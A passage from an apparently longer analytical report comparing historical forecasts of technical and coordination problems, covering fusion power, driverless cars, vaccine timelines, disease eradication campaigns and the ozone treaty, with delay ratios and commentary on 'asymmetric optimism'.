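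In November 2026, ITER's engineers lowered the seventh of the reactor's nine sections into place, and the project was about six months ahead of its revised 2024 schedule, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The cost has kept rising, and Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power* (2026) puts Europe's share alone at €25.8 billion.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, hopes to reach net energy first with SPARC, a much smaller machine that uses stronger magnets. SPARC was about 80% complete in August, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026). Writing for the company that month in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) expected SPARC to start operating within months. China aims for commercial fusion by 2050,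 according to *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

### Forecasts that depended on money

Fusion researchers often reply that governments never paid for the work that the early dates depended on. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion start-up, told Gizmodo that the optimism had assumed steady funding. He said politics instead led to periods with little funding, when experienced people left for other fields, and many never came back.

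The best evidence for this defence is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from ERDA, the US government's energy research agency. The plan described five levels of effort, called Logics, rather than offering a single date.

| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Might never operate |
| II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for money | Early 21st century |
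| III | Ample but limited | 1998 |
| IV | Money only a secondary constraint | Early to mid-1990s |
| V | Every reasonable request met at once | About 1990 |

Under Logic III, annual spending would have risen from $410 million in 1978 to $879 million in 1988, in 1978 prices. By 1990 the government had spent about $11 billion, in 1990 prices, of the roughly $36 billion that the 1976 estimates implied for the whole programme. Under Logic III, more than half the total would have been spent by then. Actual funding was closer to Logic I, under which the planners had warned that a practical reactor might never arrive, so the lack of one doesn't show that their forecast was wrong.

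One part of the plan did get its money, so we can partly test the engineering. The planners expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton to start in mid-1981. It started in December 1982, a delay ratio of 1.3. But researchers did not use tritium in it until late 1993, and its best Q was below 0.3, although its designers had hoped for close to 1. More money would probably have brought a demonstration reactor closer, but the physics was also harder than the planners had thought.

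Another reason funding and engineering are hard to separate is that slow progress gives a government grounds to cut a budget, which slows progress further. Some of the funding shortfall may therefore be a result of technical trouble rather than an independent cause of delay.

It would be unfair to accuse ERDA's planners of misjudging politics, because they wrote that others would decide the funding and did not say which Logic they expected. Anyone who quoted 1998 as the likely date was assuming that the funding it required would come. Suppose an expert in 1976 gave a demonstration reactor an 80% chance by 1998 with full funding and 5% without it. If the expert thought full funding was as likely as not, the overall forecast would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%. With only a 10% chance of full funding, it would be 12.5%, a 30-point difference that comes entirely from the judgement about Congress.

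Fusion experts had some reason to expect the money, because oil was expensive and in 1980 Congress passed a law that set the goal of a demonstration plant around the end of the century. Congress then failed to provide the money. Somebody who had relied on that law would have been too optimistic about coordination, which is the opposite of what asymmetric optimism predicts. The funding defence therefore makes the experts' engineering judgment look better without suggesting that they were too pessimistic about politics.

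### Promises of cars without drivers

Here, a car counts as driverless if nobody inside has to be ready to take over. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of Google's experimental cars. Google's project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in suburban Phoenix in October 2020 and in San Francisco in June 2024.

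| Forecaster and date | Target | Due | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | "Ordinary people" can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Public driverless service, October 2020 | 1.6 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Ride-hailing cars without steering wheels, in high volume | 2021 | Ford gave up in 2022 | At least 1.9 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Large driverless taxi services in dense cities | 2019 | Small paid service in San Francisco, June 2022 | 2.2 for the small service |
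| Waymo, March 2018 | Enough new cars for a million trips a day | 2022 | Over 70,000 a day in November 2026 | At least 1.8 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | A few cars with an employee aboard, June 2025 | At least 4.5 |

Brin's forecast was right on a loose reading, because from April 2017 Waymo gave rides to selected members of the public around Phoenix with an employee at the wheel. The other forecasts included a scale as well as a date, and their largest errors were in scale. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, about 7% of the daily rate it had described in 2018.

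Waymo's cars seem to be safe where they operate. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo has an interest in this comparison, but the gap is large enough that a good deal of error in the method would not erase it. There is too little data to compare deaths reliably, because American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million.

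### Engineering, regulators and cost

Musk's forecast of September 2015 is unusually useful because it separated the technical problem from the political one. He told a Danish newspaper that full autonomy would be technically possible in about three years, and that regulators would then take another one to three years to allow it, depending on the country. But Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017 and Arizona explicitly allowed them in early 2018, both before Tesla had a car that could run without a driver. For those states, Musk was too optimistic about engineering and too pessimistic about government, as asymmetric optimism predicts. This is only one forecast, though, and regulators in much of Europe took far longer.

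Experience in the same two states suggests that engineering problems caused most of the early delay. Driverless taxis were legal there, but Waymo did not open its service to the public until 2020. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car's software had repeatedly reclassified her and did not account for pedestrians away from a crossing. An employee was behind the wheel but had not been watching the road.

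Regulation mattered more in other cases. Ford's car without a steering wheel needed an exemption from federal safety standards, and the law capped such exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. The House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the cap in 2017, but the Senate did not. California did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023, almost three years after the service near Phoenix opened.

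The causes often overlap. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A scorer could put this down to regulation, because the state gave the order, or to technology, because the cars had failed to handle roadworks and a company worried about a serious crash might have stopped them anyway. Fear of liability is hard to measure for the same reason, since it delays a launch only while the car still makes expensive mistakes.

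High costs ended several self-driving projects whose cars could already drive fairly well. When Ford closed its self-driving partnership in 2022, its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its Cruise subsidiary before ending the taxi business in December 2024. By then Cruise had lost its California permit because one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian and the company had not been open with the state about it. Engineering, regulation and cost all contributed to Cruise's failure, and a delay ratio cannot show how much each contributed.

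### What the forecasters had to gain

Most of these people stood to benefit if others believed them. Tesla had been selling a "Full Self-Driving" option since 2016, and within two weeks of Musk's promise of a million robotaxis it was raising more than $2 billion from investors. General Motors gave its 2019 date at a presentation to investors, and six months later SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise. In fusion, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) reported that it had raised a total of $4 billion. Takeda, who found that the wait for fusion was shrinking, co-founded a fusion start-up.

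A forecaster who benefits from being believed may still be sincere. General Motors lost billions on its own forecast, which is hard to explain if its managers privately thought it was false. Bhabha had little to gain from promoting fusion, since India's nuclear programme was about fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. For the same reason, his optimism is hard to explain as enthusiasm for his own field, though fusion was a neighbouring one.

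Prestige can be an incentive, just as money can. John Cockcroft ran the British laboratory that built Zeta, a large fusion machine, and told the press in early 1958 that he was "90 per cent certain" it had produced a controlled fusion reaction. Within months, the laboratory's scientists found that the signal behind this claim had another cause. That September, Cockcroft endorsed Thonemann's estimate of ten years to break-even and said it would take at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was practicable.

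Even if engineers judged technical and coordination problems equally well, sales incentives could make them seem more optimistic about the technical ones. Companies can sell shares to fund reactors or robotaxis but not treaties, so people raising money will publish many hopeful forecasts about machines and few about agreements. To compare the two fairly, a researcher would need private estimates, or forecasts from engineers with no financial interest in the technology.

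### What the sceptics predicted

Some people inside both fields were much more cautious. After the 1958 conference, an IAEA official wrote in an internal memo that industrial fusion was "very far away", if any of the current methods worked at all, and that specialists already knew this. Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, gave a longer timescale than Cockcroft did, but he was still too optimistic. According to the IAEA's booklet, he predicted that people would be able to exploit fusion energy before the end of the century.

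Lawrence Lidsky, a fusion engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised on the 1976 plan. In *The Trouble with Fusion* (1983), he argued that a reactor running on deuterium and tritium would be so complex and expensive that no power company would want one, even if it worked. Nobody has yet built a reactor that could test this claim.

Sceptics of laser fusion were too pessimistic about the physics. The National Ignition Facility missed its September 2012 target for ignition, and a US government review in 2016 questioned whether the laser as it then stood would ever reach it. The facility achieved ignition in 2022, with slightly more laser energy and better fuel capsules.

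The same thing happened with cars. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to reduce to rules for a computer. By 2010 Google's test cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people aboard to take over when necessary. In January 2018, at the height of the optimism, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would be able to pick people up and drop them off anywhere within part of a major American city before 2032. Waymo came close to that in San Francisco in 2024, though its cars don't stop at every address. Brooks was right to dismiss the carmakers' dates but probably overcorrected by several years.

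The most accurate forecast of the period may have come from Google. In March 2016 Chris Urmson, who led its self-driving project, said that newspapers gave dates ranging from three years to thirty and that both were partly right, because the cars would arrive in easy places long before difficult ones. They arrived in the Phoenix suburbs four and a half years later. Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the same year that cars able to drive themselves in every situation would not arrive until about 2075. The freeway suspension in November 2026 shows that they have not arrived yet, but it will take decades to find out whether Shladover was too pessimistic as well.

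## Vaccines and the eradication of diseases

Fusion and arms treaties involve different professions as well as different problems. Public health allows a closer comparison because the same doctors and scientists deal with both technical and coordination problems. Inventing a vaccine is mainly a technical problem, while getting it to everyone who needs it is mainly a coordination problem. Experts in this field have badly misjudged both, sometimes because they were too optimistic and sometimes because they were too pessimistic.

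### The AIDS vaccine promised in 1984

On 23 April 1984, US health secretary Margaret Heckler announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus HIV. McGinnis (1984), an official in her department, sent colleagues her written statement. In it, she said she believed that a new way of growing the virus would make a vaccine possible, and added, "We hope to have such a vaccine ready for testing in about two years." People often remember her as promising a vaccine within two years, but the written statement expressed only a hope that one would be ready for testing by then.

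Others soon restated this more strongly. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), an official briefing paper from the same day, replaced the hope with a statement that a vaccine "should be ready for clinical testing". NZPA-Reuter's *Researchers claim A.I.D.S. breakthrough* reported that one "might be developed within two years". Even the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* describes Heckler as hoping that a vaccine could be "produced" in that time.

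The delay ratio depends heavily on the forecast's wording. The first American trial of a candidate vaccine in people began in 1987, which gives Heckler's actual forecast a ratio of about 1.7. If she had promised a vaccine ready for use, the ratio would now be at least 21, because there still isn't one. Large trials failed in 2003 and 2007. In 2009 a vaccine tested in Thailand reduced infections by about 31%, which was too little for general use. Researchers stopped trials of other designs in 2020, 2021 and 2023.

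It is unclear where this optimistic estimate came from. A page on the website of National History Day, an American school competition, quotes Heckler as recalling that Robert Gallo, the virologist whose laboratory made the discovery, told her two years when she asked him. If she remembered correctly, the estimate came from a technical expert talking about his own work. The science journalist Judith Randal questioned the timetable in a column for MIT Technology Review.

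### Thirty-seven years to a malaria vaccine

In August 1984 the head of the US Agency for International Development announced a breakthrough against malaria and said a vaccine should be ready for use around the world within five years. Scientists had just copied the gene for a protein that coats the malaria parasite when a mosquito injects it. In 1987 researchers built a vaccine called RTS,S around that protein. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended it for general use in October 2021, about 37 years after the five-year forecast, which gives a delay ratio of 7.4.

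Some of that delay had little to do with biology. Malaria mostly kills poor children in Africa, so companies could expect few profits from a vaccine. After the last large trial ended in 2014, WHO wanted pilot schemes in three countries to check the vaccine's safety and find out whether parents would bring their children back for four doses. Those schemes did not start until 2019. But the ratio would be 6 even if we counted only the years up to 2014. The vaccine was also weaker than people had hoped. In the trial, four doses prevented a little over a third of malaria cases in young children over about four years. WHO recommended a second vaccine, R21, in 2023.

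### COVID-19 vaccines that arrived early

After two such failures, vaccine experts had good reason to be cautious in 2020. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 of them in late June. They had a median of 25 years' experience with vaccines, and most were Canadian. Twenty worked in universities and six in industry. Each gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for three milestones in the United States or Canada. The paper summarised the answers as medians. The table takes its dates from *Expert opinion*, a university news article in the McGill Reporter, which calls them averages.

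| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial with at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | 9 November 2020 |
| Vaccine for people at highest risk | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | 14 December 2020 |
| Vaccine for the general public | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | 19 April 2021, when all American adults became eligible |

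Every milestone came before the typical expert's soonest date. The delay ratios, measured against the experts' best guesses, are between 0.5 and 0.65. The experts also gave a median chance of 40% that the first large trial would show no benefit, and 30% that the first widely used vaccine would need the US regulator's most serious safety warning, but neither happened. Those two probabilities might have been reasonable, but all five answers erred toward pessimism.

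American officials had been talking about a vaccine in early 2021. Stephen Broomell, who co-wrote the survey, told McGill Reporter that many government projections were "overly optimistic", but the officials' projections turned out to be more accurate than the experts'. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* describes a much larger survey from May 2020, in which most of more than 1,000 virus researchers thought a vaccine likely within 18 months. The researchers who ran it thought this very optimistic, since a new vaccine usually takes ten years and the first one for Ebola had taken five. The first approval came 326 days after scientists sequenced the virus, according to *Pandemic preparedness and response*.

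### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

The three diseases differ greatly as vaccine targets. Most people who catch COVID-19 recover because their immune systems clear the virus, so a vaccine only had to prompt a response that the body already produces. Almost nobody clears HIV, which copies itself into the DNA of the cells it infects and changes so fast that antibodies against one version often don't work against the next. The malaria parasite has about 5,000 genes and changes form several times inside the body, and even people who catch malaria repeatedly become only partly immune.

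Researchers also started with more knowledge in 2020 than in 1984, when scientists had known about HIV for barely a year. By 2020 they could draw on almost two decades of work on SARS and MERS, two related coronaviruses. They already knew which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape, and they had a way to make a vaccine from a genetic sequence within weeks.

Government funding then cut much of the waiting. A company normally finishes one stage of testing before it pays for the next, and builds a factory only once it knows the vaccine works, because most candidates fail. In 2020 governments took on a large part of that risk, so companies could make doses while they were still testing them. A timeline in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out* includes an American deal with AstraZeneca in May and $472 million for Moderna in July, as its final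 trial began. The United States authorised the first vaccine by 11 December, and nurses were giving it to the public three days later.

The epidemic sped up the trials, because researchers testing a vaccine have to wait until enough volunteers fall ill. Pfizer's trial had two groups of about equal size, one given the vaccine and the other a placebo. Of the 170 people who caught COVID-19, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. If the virus had been less widespread, the same trial could have taken years.

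Kane's experts may have judged the science fairly well but underestimated what governments would spend. If so, part of their error was pessimism about coordination, as with the energy forecasters who expected too few solar panels. The survey had no separate question about funding, so we can't tell from it whether this happened.

COVAX, an international scheme to supply COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply, and India, which was to make many of COVAX's doses, stopped exporting them during its own outbreak. In this pandemic the technical work beat experts' forecasts while the coordination fell short of its organisers' plans, the reverse of what asymmetric optimism predicts. However, COVAX's target was partly a way to raise money, so its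 organisers may never have expected to meet it.

### Goals for wiping out diseases

Eradicating a disease means permanently stopping its spread in every country, which makes it one of the most demanding tests of worldwide coordination. If one country gives up, the disease can spread from there back to the others. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, has set several eradication goals.

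| Disease and source of the goal | Time allowed | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, World Health Assembly, 1955 | 6–10 years for each national campaign to reach its last phase | WHO gave up the time limit in 1969 | No single date to score |
| Smallpox, Soviet proposal, 1958 | Ten years | Last natural case in October 1977 | 1.9 |
| Smallpox, intensified plan, from January 1967 | Ten years | The same | 1.1 |
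| Polio, World Health Assembly, 1988 | By 2000 | 99 cases from wild virus in 2024 | At least 3.1 |
| Guinea worm, World Health Assembly, 1991 | By the end of 1995 | 15 human cases in 2024 | At least 7.7 |

Every goal in the table was too optimistic, including the one that was nearly met. But the ratios don't reflect how much progress was made. Polio paralysed an estimated 350,000 people in 1988, and about 3.5 million people a year had Guinea worm in the mid-1980s. Although both campaigns still officially count as failures, they have reduced annual cases by well over 99% since then.

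The malaria campaign was by far the largest of its time. It relied mainly on the insecticide DDT, which stays on walls for months and kills mosquitoes that rest there after biting. Spraying had already rid Greece, Italy and other places of the disease. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of WHO's official history, the planners thought they had all the tools they needed and only had to apply them properly. They saw no need for research into alternatives. They also left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, where mosquitoes bred all year and nobody had run a successful campaign, and said little about the omission afterwards.

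Fred Soper, who directed the regional health agency for the Americas, was the campaign's great enthusiast, with some reason. In 1939 he had set out to remove an African mosquito from north-east Brazil. Most people considered this hopeless, but his staff of about 4,000 finished in less than two years. When the malaria researcher Wilbur Downs told Mexican officials that the clay in mud walls absorbed DDT and broke it down, Soper took him by the neck and shook him. Soon afterwards Downs's superiors told him they would close his project.

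By 1966, 59% of people in malarial areas lived where eradication campaigns had reached the last two phases, up from 26% in 1959. But an expert committee found that only 12 of 42 national programmes were making satisfactory progress. Some mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, and the work was costing poor countries more than they could afford. Soper and his colleagues had been too hopeful about both the insecticide and the governments, and malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year.

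### Who doubted that smallpox could go

The assembly that adopted malaria eradication in May 1955 rejected smallpox eradication as unrealistic at the same meeting. Smallpox was later eradicated, but malaria eradication proved impossible. The delegates' mistake was mostly about how the two diseases behave. General optimism or pessimism about cooperation doesn't explain both decisions, because both campaigns needed the same governments to work together.

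In 1958 the Soviet virologist Viktor Zhdanov revived the idea of eradicating smallpox worldwide. He allowed ten years for this in his report, though the resolution his delegation drafted implied only four or five. The Soviet Union had stopped smallpox in 1936 by making vaccination compulsory, and Zhdanov thought other countries could do the same. This was very optimistic about coordination, since few governments could enforce a law in every village. The World Health Assembly agreed to the plan but provided almost no money. WHO estimated that vaccinating 977 million people would cost about $98 million, but its smallpox budget for 1960 was $190,640. As with the American fusion plan of 1976, nobody can say whether Zhdanov's timetable would have worked with proper funding.

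In 1966, a proposal for a serious attempt to eradicate smallpox passed with 60 votes, two more than it needed. WHO's director-general, Marcelino Candau, privately told his regional directors that he doubted eradication was possible. The malaria campaign was failing, and Candau feared that a second failure would discredit the organisation. He also thought that, for eradication to succeed, countries had to build up their basic health services first. The director of WHO's South-East Asia office wrote that weak administration, poverty and lack of money made eradication unlikely there "in the near future".

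Donald Henderson, the American doctor who ran the campaign from 1966, gives a sharper account in *Smallpox* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2008). He thought Candau had asked for an American to lead it so that the United States would share the blame when it failed. Isao Arita, who later took over from Henderson, remembered Candau defending the goal before WHO's board. Both accounts could be true, since Candau could easily have defended the goal in public while doubting it in private.

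René Dubos, a leading microbiologist, made the fullest case against eradication in *Man Adapting* (1965), which Henderson quotes at length in *Smallpox Eradication*. Dubos thought the technical difficulties were hardly worth discussing, because human nature would bring eradication programmes to "a gentle and silent death". He thought governments could easily make smallpox vaccination compulsory, but people in most of the world would rather buy a vaccination certificate than be vaccinated, and some doctor would always sell them one. Henderson believed that most scientists shared this view.

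Dubos, a scientist, comes closer to asymmetric optimism than anyone else in this history. He dismissed a project because he expected people not to cooperate, and the project succeeded. But he was not optimistic about the technical side either. In a line from the same book, quoted in Today in Science History's *René Dubos Quotes*, he called the eradication of microbial disease "a will-o'-the-wisp" that led to "hazy biological concepts and half truths".

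The doubters may also have been right about the odds. Henderson wrote that the campaign succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins", and that lucky political and natural events had repeatedly saved it. Someone who gave it a 20% chance in 1966 might have been well calibrated. Henderson co-wrote the official history and had an interest in making his achievement sound difficult. But his account of luck also makes the sceptics look better, and he had no reason to flatter them.

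### Why smallpox was easier

Smallpox had several features that no other target shared. It infected only humans, so it could not return from animals. The planners of a worldwide campaign against yellow fever expected to finish in the Americas in about five years, but the campaign became hopeless in 1932, when scientists found the virus in jungle animals. Everyone infected with smallpox also developed an obvious rash. A campaign against yaws, a disfiguring skin disease, treated 50 million people before blood tests showed that many more had the infection without symptoms.

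The vaccine was unusually good as well. One dose protected people for ten years or more, and teams could carry the freeze-dried kind without refrigeration. A new forked needle used a quarter of the normal dose, and *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) reports that a vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes. Quality control mattered just as much. In 1967 perhaps 80% or more of the vaccine intended for the campaign was seriously substandard, and by 1973 all of it met the standard. Once they had reliable vaccine, Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had set up a system for tracking outbreaks.

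Elsewhere, tracking outbreaks was decisive. In 1964 a WHO committee had concluded that campaigns must vaccinate 100% of the population. Henderson's teams instead tried to find each case quickly and vaccinate the people around it. Smallpox spread more slowly than described in textbooks, so a ring of immune people could stop an outbreak. In eastern Nigeria, a team short of vaccine vaccinated about 750,000 of 12 million people, or 6%, and largely ended the outbreaks within about six months.

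That discovery made the coordination problem much smaller. Dubos's argument about forged certificates was serious as long as a campaign needed almost everyone to cooperate. A campaign that needs only the neighbours of each patient to cooperate can succeed even if many other people refuse. The doubters were wrong partly because they had assumed a method that the campaign later dropped. The better method came from research rather than diplomacy. Henderson writes in *Eradication* that the campaign would very probably have failed without research, which senior WHO officials had opposed because they thought they already knew enough.

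Eradicating smallpox still took a great deal of organisation. In India, where reports from clinics arrived too late, 130,000 health workers searched villages and eventually every house. One state had been reporting about 500 cases a week, and the first search found 10,000. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War. Other governments gave WHO only $79,500 in cash for smallpox between 1967 and 1973. International support eventually came to about $98 million, twice the 1966 estimate, without adjusting for inflation.

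Polio lacks most of the features that made smallpox easier to eradicate. Only about one infected child in 200 becomes paralysed, so the virus can spread far before anyone notices. The oral vaccine needs several doses and has to stay cold. The weakened virus in it can also regain its strength and spread, as it did in Nigeria, where it caused 278 confirmed cases between 2005 and 2009. Politics added to the difficulty. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria suspended vaccination because of rumours that the vaccine caused infertility, and polio spread from there to countries that had been free of it. Conflict has kept vaccinators out of parts of Pakistan and Afghanistan, the last two countries where the wild virus is established.

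The campaign against Guinea worm is the best evidence for what coordination can do with hardly any technology. There is no vaccine and no drug that cures the disease. People catch the worm by drinking from ponds that contain its larvae, and the campaign has relied on cloth filters, safer wells and persuading patients to stay out of the water. Volunteers in thousands of villages did most of this work. Civil wars have slowed the last stage, and so have infections in dogs, which health workers in Chad have unexpectedly found in large numbers since 2012.

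### Too much hope or too little

Henderson and Klepac counted seven worldwide eradication campaigns by 2013, against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws, malaria, smallpox, polio and Guinea worm. The first four failed, smallpox succeeded, and the polio and Guinea worm campaigns are still running. Someone who had doubted all five finished campaigns would have been right about four. Governments have also eradicated an animal disease, the cattle plague rinderpest. They began a joint campaign in 1994 to eliminate it by 2010, and declared it gone in 2011.

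This record is mostly one of optimism among public health specialists setting goals for their own profession, so it fits own-field optimism better than asymmetric optimism. These specialists expected too much of both their tools and governments. Unrecognized biological obstacles ended the campaigns against yellow fever and yaws, and the malaria campaign suffered from both insecticide-resistant mosquitoes and waning donor support.

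The record may overstate how hopeful experts were, for two reasons. As with fusion, people raising money may announce dates they privately doubt. Henderson and Klepac call the 1988 decision to eradicate polio "emotional", since it came with no plan or budget. The list also omits every campaign that pessimists prevented. If experts wrongly judged a disease impossible to eradicate and governments therefore never tried, there would be no result to prove them wrong. Smallpox nearly became such a case in 1966, when three fewer votes in favour would have defeated the budget.

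Henderson's later forecasts show how experience can change an expert's mind. In 1980, months after the smallpox campaign had officially succeeded, he told a conference on what to eradicate next that no other disease was suitable. The organisers of later meetings stopped inviting him. Forty-six years later, no other human disease has been eradicated. He later made an exception for Guinea worm, the campaign that depends least on a vaccine and most on villagers' cooperation. With 15 cases left in 2024, he may prove right about that too.

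## The ozone treaty, the nuclear test bans and the Baruch Plan

A treaty on a dangerous technology usually requires governments to stop doing something, whereas eradicating a disease requires them to do something together. Such a treaty is therefore closer to what international restraint on AI would involve. Three attempts left useful evidence about what people expected: the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which worked; four decades of talks about nuclear tests, which produced bans that partly worked; and the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, which failed.

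### Chemicals that destroy ozone

The ozone layer lies mostly between 15 and 30 kilometres above the ground and absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage it. Manufacturers liked CFCs because they do not burn, poison people or break down easily, and used them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and solvents for cleaning circuit boards. The gases are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Molina and Rowland, who were among the scientists who knew the problem best, called for a ban from the start.

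The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden did much the same. The European Community, whose chemical companies exported CFCs, preferred to limit its factories' capacity, which was well above their output. Each side wanted a treaty based on the policy it already had. When governments met in Vienna in March 1985, they could agree only to cooperate on research and keep talking. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s.

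Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that knowledgeable observers had long thought a treaty impossible because the science was so complicated and the governments' initial positions were so far apart. He was recalling other people's doubts after the treaty had been agreed, and he gave no odds. But the failure in Vienna makes his account believable. When talks resumed in December 1986, the Americans wanted a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, and the Europeans would consider little more than a freeze.

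Industry expected the engineering to be manageable if the law made it worthwhile. In 1986 DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The company had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In September 1986 the American producers' lobby, which still opposed deep cuts, accepted a limit on CFC growth, partly because it feared that the United States would otherwise act alone and leave European rivals free to expand.

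On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and to halve them from mid-1998. They did not yet know for certain that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence still didn't justify a drastic reduction. Three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

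Governments then tightened the treaty faster than almost anyone had proposed. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries brought that forward to 1996. Poorer countries got about ten more years and a fund to help them pay for the change. So production in richer countries had almost ended two years before the original treaty would have halved it. Every state has now ratified the treaty, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a report from the WMO, the UN's weather agency.

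### What replacing the chemicals cost

Forecasts of the cost of phasing out CFCs were too high. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that halving CFC use over ten years would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the country was committed to eliminating CFCs within three years, a much harder task, but the estimate had fallen to $2.45. American carmakers said in 1993 that air conditioning without CFCs would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a car, but by 1997 estimates of the actual cost were between $40 and $400. The Canadian company Northern Telecom spent about $1 million on eliminating CFC solvents and saved about $4 million, because it no longer had to buy them or dispose of the waste.

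These comparisons are incomplete. The agency's 1993 figure was itself an estimate, and companies that saved money were keener to publicise it than companies that lost money. Firms facing a new rule also have a reason to exaggerate its cost, just as a fusion company raising money has a reason to promise an early date. Even so, the official estimates erred in the same direction as industry's. DuPont's forecast of the timing was more accurate. The first commercial plants for HFC-134a, which became the main replacement in refrigerators and car air conditioners, opened in late 1990, giving a delay ratio of slightly under 1.

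One technical judgement behind the ozone treaty was too optimistic. Negotiators exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because they thought only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research showing that this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. The leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

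The 2022 scientific assessment for the treaty projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, provided governments kept their policies in place. These dates may change in the next assessment, which is due in full at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) by NOAA, the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere. In November NOAA (2026) still expected recovery later this century. It said unusual winds had produced the seventh-largest Antarctic hole in 48 years of monitoring, but the hole would have been even larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

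### Whether a substitute made agreement easy

Chemists had solved the problem for some products but not others before the ozone treaty, although people who doubt that the treaty is a useful precedent often say the problem was already solved.

| Use of the chemicals | What companies had in September 1987 |
|---|---|
| Spray cans | Other propellants and hand pumps, which Americans had used for years |
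| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | HFC-134a, a known compound with no large factory and unfinished safety tests |
| Cleaning circuit boards | No widely accepted replacement (AT&T announced a solvent made from citrus peel in January 1988) |
| Fire extinguishers using halons, which are related chemicals | No general replacement |

The signatories matched their promises to this list fairly closely. European countries could make much of the 50% cut by changing their spray cans, and the treaty only froze halons. The substitutes that existed in 1987 therefore help explain why governments accepted the first cuts, but not the complete phase-out, which depended on products nobody was selling yet. Companies developed those products partly because the treaty guaranteed that customers would need them, so the agreement produced some of the technical success.

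States also had an unusually strong reason to act. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the long-run cost to the United States would be $21 billion and the benefits about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. With figures like these, a country does best to cut CFCs regardless of what others do, so the situation is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. The figures depend on the dollar value the agency assigned to each life, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 60 to reverse the conclusion.

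The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out by barring members from trading CFCs with them. Only a few companies made the chemicals, and the largest could expect to sell the more expensive replacements. Someone who predicted failure by comparing the treaty with a typical environmental agreement would have missed most of these advantages.

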